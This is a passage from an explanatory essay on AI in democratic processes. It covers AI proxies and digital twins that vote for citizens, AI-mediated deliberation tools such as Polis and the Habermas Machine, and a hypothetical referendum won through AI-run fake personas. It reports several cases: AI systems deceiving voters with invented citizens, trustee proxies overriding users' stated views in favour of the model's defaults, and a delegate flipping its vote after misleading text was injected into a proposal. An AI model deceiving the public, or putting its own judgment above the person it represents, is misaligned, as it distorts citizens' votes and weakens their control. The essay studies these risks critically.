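An identity check would have stopped emails sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them. It would also discourage a tenant from criticising the office that pays her benefit. Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed the bill, argued that officials could hardly tell human comments from automated ones without invading people's privacy.

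Proof of personhood is meant to avoid this conflict. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, perhaps by examining a passport or scanning an iris, and gives her a digital credential. When she answers a consultation, the ministry can use cryptography to confirm that the credential is valid and hasn't already been used there, without learning her name. She could still lend or sell the credential. The method also doesn't restore the effort that responding once took, since a campaign can ask half a million credential holders to click a button.

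A random sample avoids the problem of who chooses to write. If a ministry questions 1,000 randomly chosen adults and they all answer, it can estimate the share who oppose its plan to within about 3 percentage points. But if 2 per cent of adults claim the benefit, the sample will include only about 20 claimants, and a mildly annoyed taxpayer will count as much as a tenant who may lose her home. The ministry could question extra claimants to hear from more of them. To learn how seriously the plan would affect people, it still needs letters or hearings where they can explain what it would do to them.

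Kreps and Kriner recommend polls and more frequent town meetings. Attending a meeting takes effort, as writing a letter once did. But meetings favour people with free evenings, just as letters favoured people who wrote easily. A minister would do best to use polls to learn how many people object to a policy, and letters and hearings to learn why.

### Fabricated support in a referendum

None of these checks would be enough if the fabricated support persuaded real citizens. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where citizens can force a national vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. An AI system funded by hidden backers drafts a law to deport undocumented migrants en masse, finds likely supporters and sends volunteers to their homes. Thousands of fake personas, presented as mothers, soldiers and factory workers,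 argue for the law online, and it passes with 58 per cent of the vote.

Every signature and every vote in this story could come from a real, eligible person, so checking identities would reveal no problem. Voters were deceived earlier, when they took the views of people who didn't exist as evidence of what their neighbours thought. This damaged their political agency, but to annul the result, a court would have to decide how much deception makes a majority's vote invalid, and the losing side could claim after almost any campaign that there had been enough.

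The argument may be persuasive partly because the proposed law is so harsh. But the deception would have been just as serious if the same hidden backers had used the same invented citizens to pass a higher housing benefit. Some of what the AI did was also harmless or even useful. Drafting a sound law used to require expensive lawyers, which kept many poorer groups from proposing one.

Altman's remedies apply mostly before the vote. He wants labels on AI-generated political content, strict penalties for those who fund or run fake campaigns, and a compulsory delay for public debate after an initiative qualifies for the vote. He concedes that people can remove the hidden marks that labels depend on, and investigators must find the backers before they can penalize them. The delay works even if nobody finds the backers, because it gives opponents time to answer and journalists time to discover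 that the factory workers are invented. It also gives the persuasion time to wear off. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months. But the backers could keep campaigning during the delay, and citizens with an honest and urgent proposal would have to wait just as long.

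## AI systems that speak or vote for individual citizens

A tenant who uses a chatbot to write to the housing minister still decides for herself what she wants. Some researchers would let AI take over part of that decision. A digital twin is a model of one person's preferences that predicts how they would answer or vote. An AI proxy goes further and states the person's preferences to others or votes on their behalf.

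### Two proposals

César Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers about an idea he proposed in 2018, starts from the failure of earlier attempts at direct democracy. Madrid lets residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals receive more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean website where citizens can vote on Senate bills attracts only a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time and attention to take part in hundreds of decisions, and that easier ways to vote won't help.

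Hidalgo suggests giving each citizen a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on every bill before parliament. She would provide answers to questionnaires and, if she wished, data on what she reads and buys, and she could correct the twin's mistakes. She would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Only she would see her twin's votes, but the system would publish the totals so that people could compare them with parliament's decision. Hidalgo wants these systems to stay unofficial and non-binding while people learn what they can do.

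In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt published by AI Frontiers, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders imagine proxies with more power. At first, a proxy would advise its user on ballot questions. Later, it might vote without asking whenever her past behaviour made her position clear, and consult her otherwise. Ballots could then contain hundreds of questions. In their most speculative version, millions of proxies debate and vote in a "massive legislature", and each person steps in on the issues she cares about most. Schneier and Sanders also worry that proxies could be biased or taken over by hackers, and that citizens could forget how to do politics.

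### How to build a digital twin

Developers first have to find out what the person thinks. They can use a questionnaire, her past votes, or an interview in which an AI asks follow-up questions.

They then give this information to a language model in one of two ways. They can prompt the model, which means adding her answers to its instructions, or fine-tune it, which means adjusting the model itself with data on people's choices. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, write the resulting prediction as

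P(y = 1 | x, p)

This is the probability that a person votes yes (y = 1), given what the system knows about her (x) and the text of the proposal (p). With prompting, everyone shares the same model and only x differs between people.

The system must then turn the probability into a vote. If each of 1,000 people has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, rounding each prediction to the more likely answer gives 1,000 votes in favour, while adding up the probabilities gives 600.

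Finally, the system shows the person its prediction and reasons, and she can correct both. Schneier and Sanders suggest that a proxy use these checks to learn how often it should consult her.

### How well the predictions match people's choices

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website that showed them two policies at a time and asked which they preferred. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used these choices to test six language models. The study is also the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

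The researchers fine-tuned each model on the choices of half the volunteers and had it predict those of the other half. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 77 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a party-line rule, under which left-wing volunteers always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. The models also correctly predicted 65 to 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

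But the researchers gave the models only each person's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, and none of their past choices. The test therefore measured how closely people's choices match those of similar people, and a twin that learned from its user might do better. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives or centrists, and graduates more accurately than people without degrees. Some answers also changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers judged such systems not ready for deployment.

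In a newer test, twins learned from their own users. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who co-wrote the study of Japanese voting advice, describes it in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. Thirty undergraduates voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that Hall would use their votes to test AI agents. They later trained personal agents by discussing their own values with them. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time on average.

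Two agents got all ten votes right. One had been asked by its student which questions it thought she would find hardest, and the other had been told by its student to argue with him. Hall calculates that agents flipping coins would produce two perfect scores about once in 4,600 tries, but coin-flipping is too weak a comparison. If all thirty agents had a 62 per cent chance of getting each vote right, at least two would score perfectly in about one class in 40. Some agents probably were better than others, but ten votes per student are too few to show which training method worked.

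Researchers have also run proxies in live discussions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent interviews her, records her views in a memory, and joins discussions in her absence. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers couldn't check each opinion against what the user thought, so they measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike, scoring 0.745, than those that followed an interview on the topic, which scored 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

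The researchers suspect that the model's own tendencies were overriding the information the agents had about their users. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. But if the researchers are right, a proxy that has only general information about its user may express the model's tendencies rather than the user's views when a new subject comes up.

### When errors reverse a result

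Suppose that 52 per cent of citizens support a higher housing benefit and that everyone has a proxy. The proxies predict correctly for 77 per cent of supporters and 77 per cent of opponents. Reported support then consists of the supporters they get right plus the opponents they get wrong:

0.52 × 0.77 + 0.48 × 0.23 = 0.40 + 0.11 = 51 per cent

The majority shrinks but survives. Now suppose the proxies are right about 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents:

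0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.364 + 0.096 = 46 per cent

The proposal now fails, although overall accuracy has fallen only from 77 to about 75 per cent.

Random errors by AI proxies are less likely to change the result of a vote when the electorate is larger. In a town of 1,000 people, they would overturn the majority about one time in five. In a country of millions with equally accurate proxies, they would almost never do so, because they would cancel out. Errors that mostly favour one side don't cancel out, so adding voters makes the wrong result more certain.

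Language models make one-sided errors about groups of voters. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how 10,912 survey respondents had voted in three American presidential elections. The models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, but their predicted vote shares for some demographic groups were wrong by 10 points or more. Asking a model several times and taking its most common answer didn't help, because it repeated the same mistakes. Telling it to be fair could double a group's error. Leaving education out of the voter profiles cut the largest error for an education group by 64 per cent in one model, but leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by over 40 per cent.

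Officials could correct the total if they knew the error rates. They could ask a random sample of citizens to vote in person, find that the proxies' votes matched the views of 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, and calculate that the recorded 46 per cent support meant actual support of 52 per cent. But the sample alone could have given them an estimate of public support. And a tenant whose proxy voted against her wishes would still have the wrong vote on record.

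Digital twins may be more useful for improving small surveys. In the Brazilian study, the choices of a random 5 per cent of volunteers accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were with the whole group. Adding predicted choices for more people raised this to about 75 per cent. A ministry could use such an estimate to decide what to investigate, without treating anyone's predicted choice as a vote.

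### Proxies as delegates and trustees

These tests treat a proxy as a delegate and measure whether it votes as the person would. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also asked models to act as trustees and vote for what would serve the person best. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters, then had four models from OpenAI and Anthropic vote for them, both as delegates and as trustees.

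As a delegate, the model simply predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would serve the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores for each option and chose the higher total:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose voting no scores 60 in each of six periods, while voting yes scores 40 in the first and 65 in the rest. Yes wins by 365 to 360 if α is 1, but loses by about 118 to 103 if α is 0.5. A second version of the test used only two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term.

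On contested issues, trustees that gave the most weight to the long term voted more like the model's default, which is the answer it gave when the researchers described no voter. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 per cent of the time as a delegate and 83 per cent as a trustee. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 per cent under delegates to 92 per cent under trustees. Votes for Republican profiles changed most, matching the defaults 19 per cent of the time under delegates and 62 per cent under trustees. The figure for Democratic profiles fell from 92 to 86 per cent.

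The researchers also chose five issues on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and carbon emissions. In three of the four models, trustee votes moved closer to the expert view. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on all five issues, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees followed the evidence or just their defaults again. The voters were also invented, so it can't show whether either kind of proxy would have served a real person well.

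A citizen might still want her AI proxy to act as a trustee on technical questions she has no time to study. Burke's voters in Bristol could judge his record and replace him, and she would need the same power over her proxy. To judge its record, she would have to know when and why it had overruled her stated view.

### Shareholder votes as a first use

Companies also hold votes, on matters such as directors' pay and climate reports, and many small investors leave their votes to their fund managers. In their shareholder paper, Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative and using company votes to test the idea for wider use. Simpler reforms have attracted little interest. For example, when the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a general voting policy in a pilot, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part.

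Under the proposal, a fund would weight each investor's predicted vote by the size of their stake, so success in company voting wouldn't show that proxies suit a system of one person, one vote. Using proxies in company voting could still show whether people check what their proxies do.

In the first large commercial use, JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside voting advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ, which would help it vote on $7 trillion of clients' assets, according to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. JPMorgan had given few details, but as the article describes it, the system would advise the bank on its votes, so it would not have to learn what each client wants.

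Hall built small versions of both kinds of system. His personal delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, recommended the vote he would have cast on a difficult proposal about Microsoft and human rights, for the same reasons. When he added misleading text to the proposal, the delegate reversed its recommendation. His second system imitated ISS, one of two firms that dominate shareholder voting advice. It agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 proposals, but small changes to its instructions noticeably changed that figure. Whoever writes the instructions therefore takes over some of the influence that human advisers had. Hall also expects campaigns to test the wording of ballot measures on popular AI models, much as they now test slogans on voters.

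### Preferences and consent

Even an accurate proxy can only report a preference that the person already has. Hall's students often weren't sure what they thought. Claude sometimes put into words a principle they recognised as their own, but at other times they felt it was doing their thinking for them. Low and Duys's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a parent whose agent asks her about banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if it asks how worried she is about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. She has no settled view for the agent to report until she has thought about both questions.

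Hidalgo replies that twins could encourage debate, because people would want to discuss why a "congress of avatars" had voted differently from the real one. A proxy can also help its user form a view by arguing with her, as one student's agent did. But arguing takes time, and the main reason to have a proxy was to save time. On Habermolt, the agents do most of the reading and arguing, so their users have few chances to change their minds.

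A system that correctly predicts how a tenant would vote still needs her consent to vote for her. Similarly, the economist who secretly corrected the income limit for housing benefit chose the right figure but had no authority to impose it. Low and Duys agree that learning what someone would prefer is "a long way from holding a mandate".

Defenders can answer that representation has never required consent to every decision. Voters authorise a member of parliament for years at a time. A citizen who sets up her own proxy, sees each vote and can dismiss it at any time has arguably given clearer permission. This is a good argument for people who monitor their proxies, but few Habermolt users did. Of 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one, although the site sent weekly emails that highlighted an action to review. Low and Duys think users had little reason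 to check because nothing depended on the outcome. Users might check binding votes more often, but a proxy that votes on hundreds of questions would also give them far more to check.

This defence can't apply to twins of people who never asked for them, such as the ones researchers build to estimate how non-voters would have voted. For people who can't attend a meeting, Low and Duys argue more modestly that an agent they can correct is better than no voice. That argument is more convincing for a tenants' committee that would otherwise hear from nobody than for an election in which everyone can already vote.

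### Bargaining between issues

Parties offer voters a bundle of policies, and the Brazilian study suggests that people's preferences often don't fit the bundles. Proxies would let citizens vote on each policy separately. But separate votes give a mild preference as much weight as a desperate need. Suppose that 30 per cent of citizens badly need a higher housing benefit, another 30 per cent badly need rural buses, and everyone mildly opposes any proposal they don't need. Each proposal then loses by 70 to 30. Representatives of the two groups could agree to support both, and both would pass with 60 per cent. Such deals can also waste public money, but separate votes prevent the good deals as well as the bad ones.

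Hidalgo replies that sponsors could rewrite a bill that lacked support and put it to the twins again. In Schneier and Sanders's legislature, the proxies themselves would negotiate. Hall tested something similar by giving his students' agents 100 tokens each to trade for votes on three contested proposals. One agent sold its vote on the issue its student cared least about, then used the tokens to buy votes on the others. But many agents spent tokens on votes they already had, one voted against all of its student's preferences, and another conceded the proposal its student cared about most.

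The agents had little information about how much their students cared about each issue or what they would give up for it. The tokens were also worth nothing outside the game. Better-prepared agents might bargain well, but they would need to know far more about their users than how those users would vote on each proposal.

### Unequal proxies and their providers

A politician who has published several books can give a digital twin more to learn from than a tenant who rarely writes. More data may not make the twin more accurate, since Habermolt agents with longer user profiles didn't write more distinctive opinions. But if accuracy does differ between groups, their members will have unequal influence. A proxy that is right 70 per cent of the time and wrong 30 per cent gives its user, on average, 0.4 of a vote, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time gives 0.6.

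Schneier and Sanders point out that political participation is already unequal and that equal access to proxies could help poorer citizens. For someone who never votes, 0.4 of a vote is better than none. As a group, though, people with weaker proxies can lose a vote they should have won, as the supporters of the housing benefit did.

The provider can also influence what a proxy says, deliberately or not. Hidalgo's marketplace would let users leave a biased provider. The system would publish each algorithm's estimated accuracy and bias, and users would keep their personal data in their own stores, making it easier to switch. This would help protect against a company that favoured one party, but only if there were enough real alternatives. Hall fears that a few systems could dominate, in which case lobbyists would need to influence only a few models. Models from different companies may also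 behave similarly. Agents that Habermolt users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as the site's own agents did.

### Proxies that only advise

Many of these problems become smaller if the AI only advises and the citizen casts the vote. She can reject a wrong prediction, and nobody has to treat the prediction as her consent.

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to them, and had it recommend a party to each person. They compared each recommendation with the person's actual vote in the 2025 election, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions. For a slim majority, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It recommended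 a worse match in just over 10 per cent of cases. People with little formal education or interest in politics stood to gain most, which supports the hope that AI could reduce political inequality.

However, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. The respondents never saw the advice, so the study can't show whether they would have followed it. They may also have voted for good reasons unrelated to the three issues. People who know least about the parties have the most to gain from advice, but they might also find it hardest to notice a slant.

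Hall recommends using AI as one adviser among several, and he no longer lets his own delegate vote unsupervised. This gives up much of what Hidalgo hoped for, because a citizen can't read recommendations on hundreds of bills. If she approves them unread, the adviser becomes her proxy without her having decided to have one. A service could make this less likely by sometimes asking for her answer before giving its own. Comparing the two answers would also show how often it was wrong about her.

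## AI in public deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before a decision and may change their minds. Governments sometimes organise it through citizens' assemblies, groups of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Assemblies are expensive, and few people can take part in each one. Researchers have therefore built software that gathers views from hundreds or thousands of people and looks for positions they share.

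Polis ranks statements that participants write themselves. The Habermas Machine drafts one statement for a whole group to endorse. Generative social choice produces a short list of statements that covers the group's main positions.

### How Polis finds agreement

The makers of Polis designed it in response to communication problems during the Iranian protests of 2009–10 and Occupy Wall Street in 2011, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). It uses statistical methods that predate language models.

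Suppose a housing ministry uses Polis to ask how local offices should apply the income limit for housing benefit. Officials write some opening statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Participants can also add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and turns the table into a map that places people who vote alike close together. It then divides the people on the map into two to five groups.

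For each group, the software estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement:

(agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, as the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains. The software then multiplies the estimates for all the groups to get the statement's score. Suppose there are two groups, and 1,000 people in each vote on three statements:

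| Statement | Support in group A | Support in group B | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly pay over a year | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Exempt single parents from the limit | 100% | 30% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Double the limit | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 |

The exemption for single parents has the highest average support, but the proposal to average weekly pay ranks first because most people in both groups accept it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the assumption behind this ranking the "bridging hypothesis", which holds that an opinion is representative if people in different groups are likely to approve of it. This is a sensible way to look for compromises, but it can rank a small improvement that everyone likes above a change that a minority badly needs.

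The ranking also depends on how the software groups people. Suppose 90 per cent of one half of group A and 30 per cent of the other half want to average weekly pay. If the software treats the halves as separate groups and all votes stay the same, the statement's score falls from 0.36 to 0.16. A rival statement with 58 per cent support in every group falls from 0.34 to 0.20, so it now ranks first.

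*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 conversations on Polis, which updates its opinion groups as votes arrive, starting each update from the previous one. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42 of them. Neither grouping is necessarily the right one, but reports and press coverage often present the groups as a discovery about the public.

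The organisers of Polis conversations also have a lot of influence. Across the conversations, they rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted, though the share was lower in a typical conversation. Polis doesn't tell participants whether the organisers accepted their statements. From 2018 to early 2025, the software also favoured popular statements when it chose what to show next. All else being equal, if two statements had ten votes each, one that every voter supported was 121 times as likely to appear as one that every voter opposed.

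A typical Polis participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and only about 8.5 per cent of participants were known to return later. Polis can therefore map opinions quickly, but its users exchange few reasons. According to the Computational Democracy Project, the discussion usually comes afterwards, when organisers hand the results to citizens, interest groups or officials. In 2022, for example, Austria held five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people alongside a national climate assembly that met over six weekends.

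### What vTaiwan changed

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a process for bringing public views into Taiwanese policymaking. In 2016 its developers released the code for anyone to use, at the request of Taiwan's government. Public bodies in several other countries have since adopted it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic used Polis to collect Americans' views on how its language models should behave.

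vTaiwan's best-known consultation was about Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. The results informed the national rules that followed. The government made room for taxis that passengers book through an app, but drivers still needed a professional licence.

vTaiwan could not bind ministers or parliament, and officials decided which parts of the consultation's result to put into the rules. Polis was only one of several methods in the process, and the government would have had to deal with Uber anyway. It is therefore hard to tell how different the rules would have been without Polis.

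### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and reported their results in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher known for his theory of public deliberation. It works in six steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether the state should raise housing benefit.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view.
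3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members read the winning draft and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the system chooses among them in the same way.

The voting rule, which *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) identifies as the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose two of five members rank three drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and the fifth ranks them B, A, C. Draft B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins, although only one member ranks it first. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Schulze method then uses the sizes of the majorities to choose a winner.

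The researchers tested the system with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation. Participants rated the AI's statements higher than those of human mediators for clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. That lead is modest, and the researchers considered the system's speed, fairness and ability to serve many groups more important than any superhuman skill.

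*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that groups were also less divided after the process than before it. This suggests that some people changed their minds, but it doesn't show why. They may have learned from other members' arguments, which reached them through the AI's drafts. Or the drafts themselves may have persuaded them, as short AI-written messages did in the persuasion experiments.

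Participants approved of the statements more after they were revised in response to criticism, even when the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had spent on them. The first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minorities more weight. That may help a group reach a compromise, since members of the majority may lose little by accepting a reasonable objection, but it would mislead a minister who read the statement as a measure of public opinion.

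### Generative social choice

A single statement can hide disagreements that a minister needs to know about. Fish and colleagues therefore use a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that each express a whole point of view. They also define what makes a slate fair.

Suppose that 100 people write down their views and the slate has room for five statements. A fifth of the people then have a claim to a fifth of the slate, so any 20 people who broadly agree deserve attention. Let uᵢ(α) be the rating that person i would give statement α. The slate is fair if we can assign each person i a statement ω(i) from it, with 20 people per statement, so that there is no group S, possible statement α and rating θ for which:

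- |S| ≥ 20
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for every i in S
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every i in S

If 20 or more people would all rate some statement at least θ, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that she rates at least θ. For n people and k statements, the minimum group size is n/k. Fish and colleagues call this condition balanced justified representation.

The condition protects large groups better than small ones. Suppose 30 tenants would all rate a statement about irregular working hours "excellent". At most 19 of them can have an assigned statement they rate lower, because 20 would make up a neglected group. So at least 11 must have a statement they rate "excellent" or higher. If there were only 20 such tenants, the condition would guarantee this for just one, and a group of 19 would have no guarantee.

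To build the slate, a language model first writes the statement that 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. The system assigns this statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, then repeats the process with the other 80. After five rounds, everyone has a statement.

This works if the model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly. If a group of at least 20 people would all rate some statement θ or higher, the model could write that statement for them as long as none of them has been assigned one yet. It will choose a different statement only if 20 people would all rate that one θ or higher too. The first member of the group to receive a statement must therefore rate it θ or higher.

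When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, it was wrong by 0.93 points on average, so they also tested the finished slate of statements on people. They collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion, produced five statements, and assigned one to each member of a new sample of 100. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven ratings, and only one chose a rating below "well". This is a good result on a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that participants agreed with each other, because they only rated how well a statement captured their own view.

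The rule that each statement must represent the same number of people makes the slate reflect how common each view is. A follow-up under the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), points out that a slate with one statement for a policy and one against it can be highly misleading if far more people hold one of those views. If 80 of the 100 people supported a higher housing benefit and 20 opposed it, a proportional slate of five would contain four statements representing supporters and one representing opponents.

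### Who takes part

These systems can process far more opinions than a human facilitator could, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Low and colleagues built their Habermolt agents to reduce that burden.

Using AI may also discourage some people from taking part in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by humans, and they expected it to be of lower quality. The difference was largest among people sceptical of AI's role in society and small or absent among people who saw AI as beneficial and low-risk. Most people have never tried such a system, so their attitudes may change with experience. If they don't, an AI-assisted consultation on whether housing offices should use AI to score claims could lose many of the people most likely to object.

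Participants can also manipulate systems based on language models by writing text designed to steer the result, as Gudiño-Rosero found in simulated attacks.

### Lazar and Manuali's objection

Suppose a landlord and a tenant each send their views to an AI mediator, and both approve the paragraph it writes. They have agreed on a text without having to answer each other. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that this kind of mediation leaves out much of what makes deliberation valuable. When people face their opponents and see a question from the other side, they may revise their own preferences and become more willing to compromise. A system that uses an initial survey to predict what people would accept treats their preferences as fixed.

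Lazar and Manuali also worry that the losing side has less reason to accept an outcome produced by a language model than one decided by majority vote. Losers can check a vote count, but they can't check how a model turned a thousand opinions into one statement, and a second run might produce a different one. The statement may also be popular only because it is vague.

When summarising public comments, language models tend to capture points that many people make and miss rare but important ones, such as a warning from a few tenants that a new rule would leave them homeless. When researchers used models to summarise comments on an American government consultation, the models often made small changes that significantly altered the meaning.

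Defenders of these systems have several replies. The criticism stage of the Habermas Machine lets people respond to a draft, and the fall in division suggests that their preferences weren't fixed. Fish and colleagues designed their fairness condition partly to avoid vagueness. It requires a single statement to capture each person's whole view, because a slate that spread each person's view across several statements would tend to be bland. Organisers can also hold a real vote on what the model writes. The losers could then check the count, though they still wouldn't know whether the model had overlooked a statement they would have preferred.

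Lazar and Manuali accept that human officials also write biased summaries, but they want a higher standard for AI because an official can answer for her mistakes and because one model's bias can affect every consultation that uses it. A ministry could answer for the model it chose, but only if it had tested the model's summaries against the original comments.

Another response is to bring back human discussion. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, combined an AI platform with facilitated discussion at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. They added "meaningful frictions", features designed to slow people down and prompt them to question the AI. This approach loses some of the speed that made AI attractive. Four workshops can't show whether it leads to better decisions or would work with thousands of people.

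The disagreement is partly about what the models' output is for. Lazar and Manuali oppose letting language models settle disputes, but they welcome online forums that help citizens learn what others believe and form their own views. They also think models could summarise public comments well once researchers have worked out what a good summary requires and tested for it. Other critics go further and object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses Volpe, who notes that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Offering several competing statements avoids aiming at consensus, but somebody then has to choose between them.

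### Farrell and Han's objection

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han doubt that deliberation among strangers is the right model for democracy. In their view, people mostly form political preferences as members of groups, such as parties, unions, churches and social movements. These groups also give people the power to win elections and bargain with opponents, and they can persuade members to accept a defeat because they may win next time. A random sample of citizens who meet for a few weekends can do little of this.

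Their main example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers. Its organisers meet for four hours every second Monday to work through their differences. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious and many of its Muslim members approved, but the coalition stayed together after difficult negotiations. The next year, it helped win a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate. An AI mediator might have found a statement on abortion that both sides could sign, but years of working together gave members a reason to stay despite disagreeing.

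Organised groups can also challenge the way a government runs a consultation. *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon, 2025) recounts how the French government and the Yellow Vest protesters used the same company's software in 2019. The government's site limited people to four themes, didn't let them debate and didn't show which proposals were popular. The protesters' site covered eight themes and let people argue, vote and see how proposals ranked. The protesters could offer an alternative because they were already organised.

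Organised groups may represent some people better than others. The leaders of a tenants' association, for example, may care more about long-standing members than about people on the waiting list. A random sample can include people whom no group represents. Groups may also claim more support than they have, as critics of email campaigns in California have alleged.

Farrell and Han accept that citizens' juries can play a supporting role, and suggest that the Habermas Machine might help a group with shared interests find common purposes. A tenants' association could use it to learn which demand all its members would support. Unlike a random sample of citizens, the association would then have members to campaign for that demand.

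### When officials can ignore the result

Officials can get new ideas from a consultation they are free to ignore, but they can also use it to deflect criticism. Ohren and colleagues describe "tamed consultation", in which citizens lend symbolic support to a decision that officials have already made. They also warn of an illusion of influence, in which people interact with an AI tool but can't see whether their contributions affected anything. AI could make this worse, because a minister can invite 10,000 people to take part at little expense and then cite their number as evidence of public support.

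Making the result binding would cause different problems. Participants in an open Polis conversation select themselves, the organisers decide which statements appear, and voters can't remove either group. Lazar and Manuali point out that higher stakes would also give people more reason to manipulate the system. A ministry that promised to adopt the top-ranked statement would give part of its power to whoever ran the software.

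Parliament could instead require the ministry to respond. Before the consultation, the ministry would announce which decisions were still open and how it would moderate statements. Afterwards, it would publish the votes and the statements it had rejected, so others could repeat the analysis. The minister could still act as a trustee and turn down a popular proposal, but she would have to explain why to a parliamentary committee. Rymon notes that it is still unclear what elected representatives owe to the results of mass online deliberation. A duty to explain would at least make it harder for a minister to claim public support for a policy that participants had opposed.

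The committee could still accept a weak excuse, especially if nobody outside parliament was paying attention. This makes organised groups useful even to supporters of citizens' assemblies. An assembly usually disbands after it reports, but a tenants' association can keep asking what happened to the recommendations and remind its members of the answer at the next election.

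## AI in parties, parliaments and public office

The politicians who receive such recommendations also use AI in their work. Parliaments use it for clerical tasks, a Japanese party uses it to collect ideas for its manifesto, and Albania's government has given an AI system the title of minister.

### Help with parliamentary work

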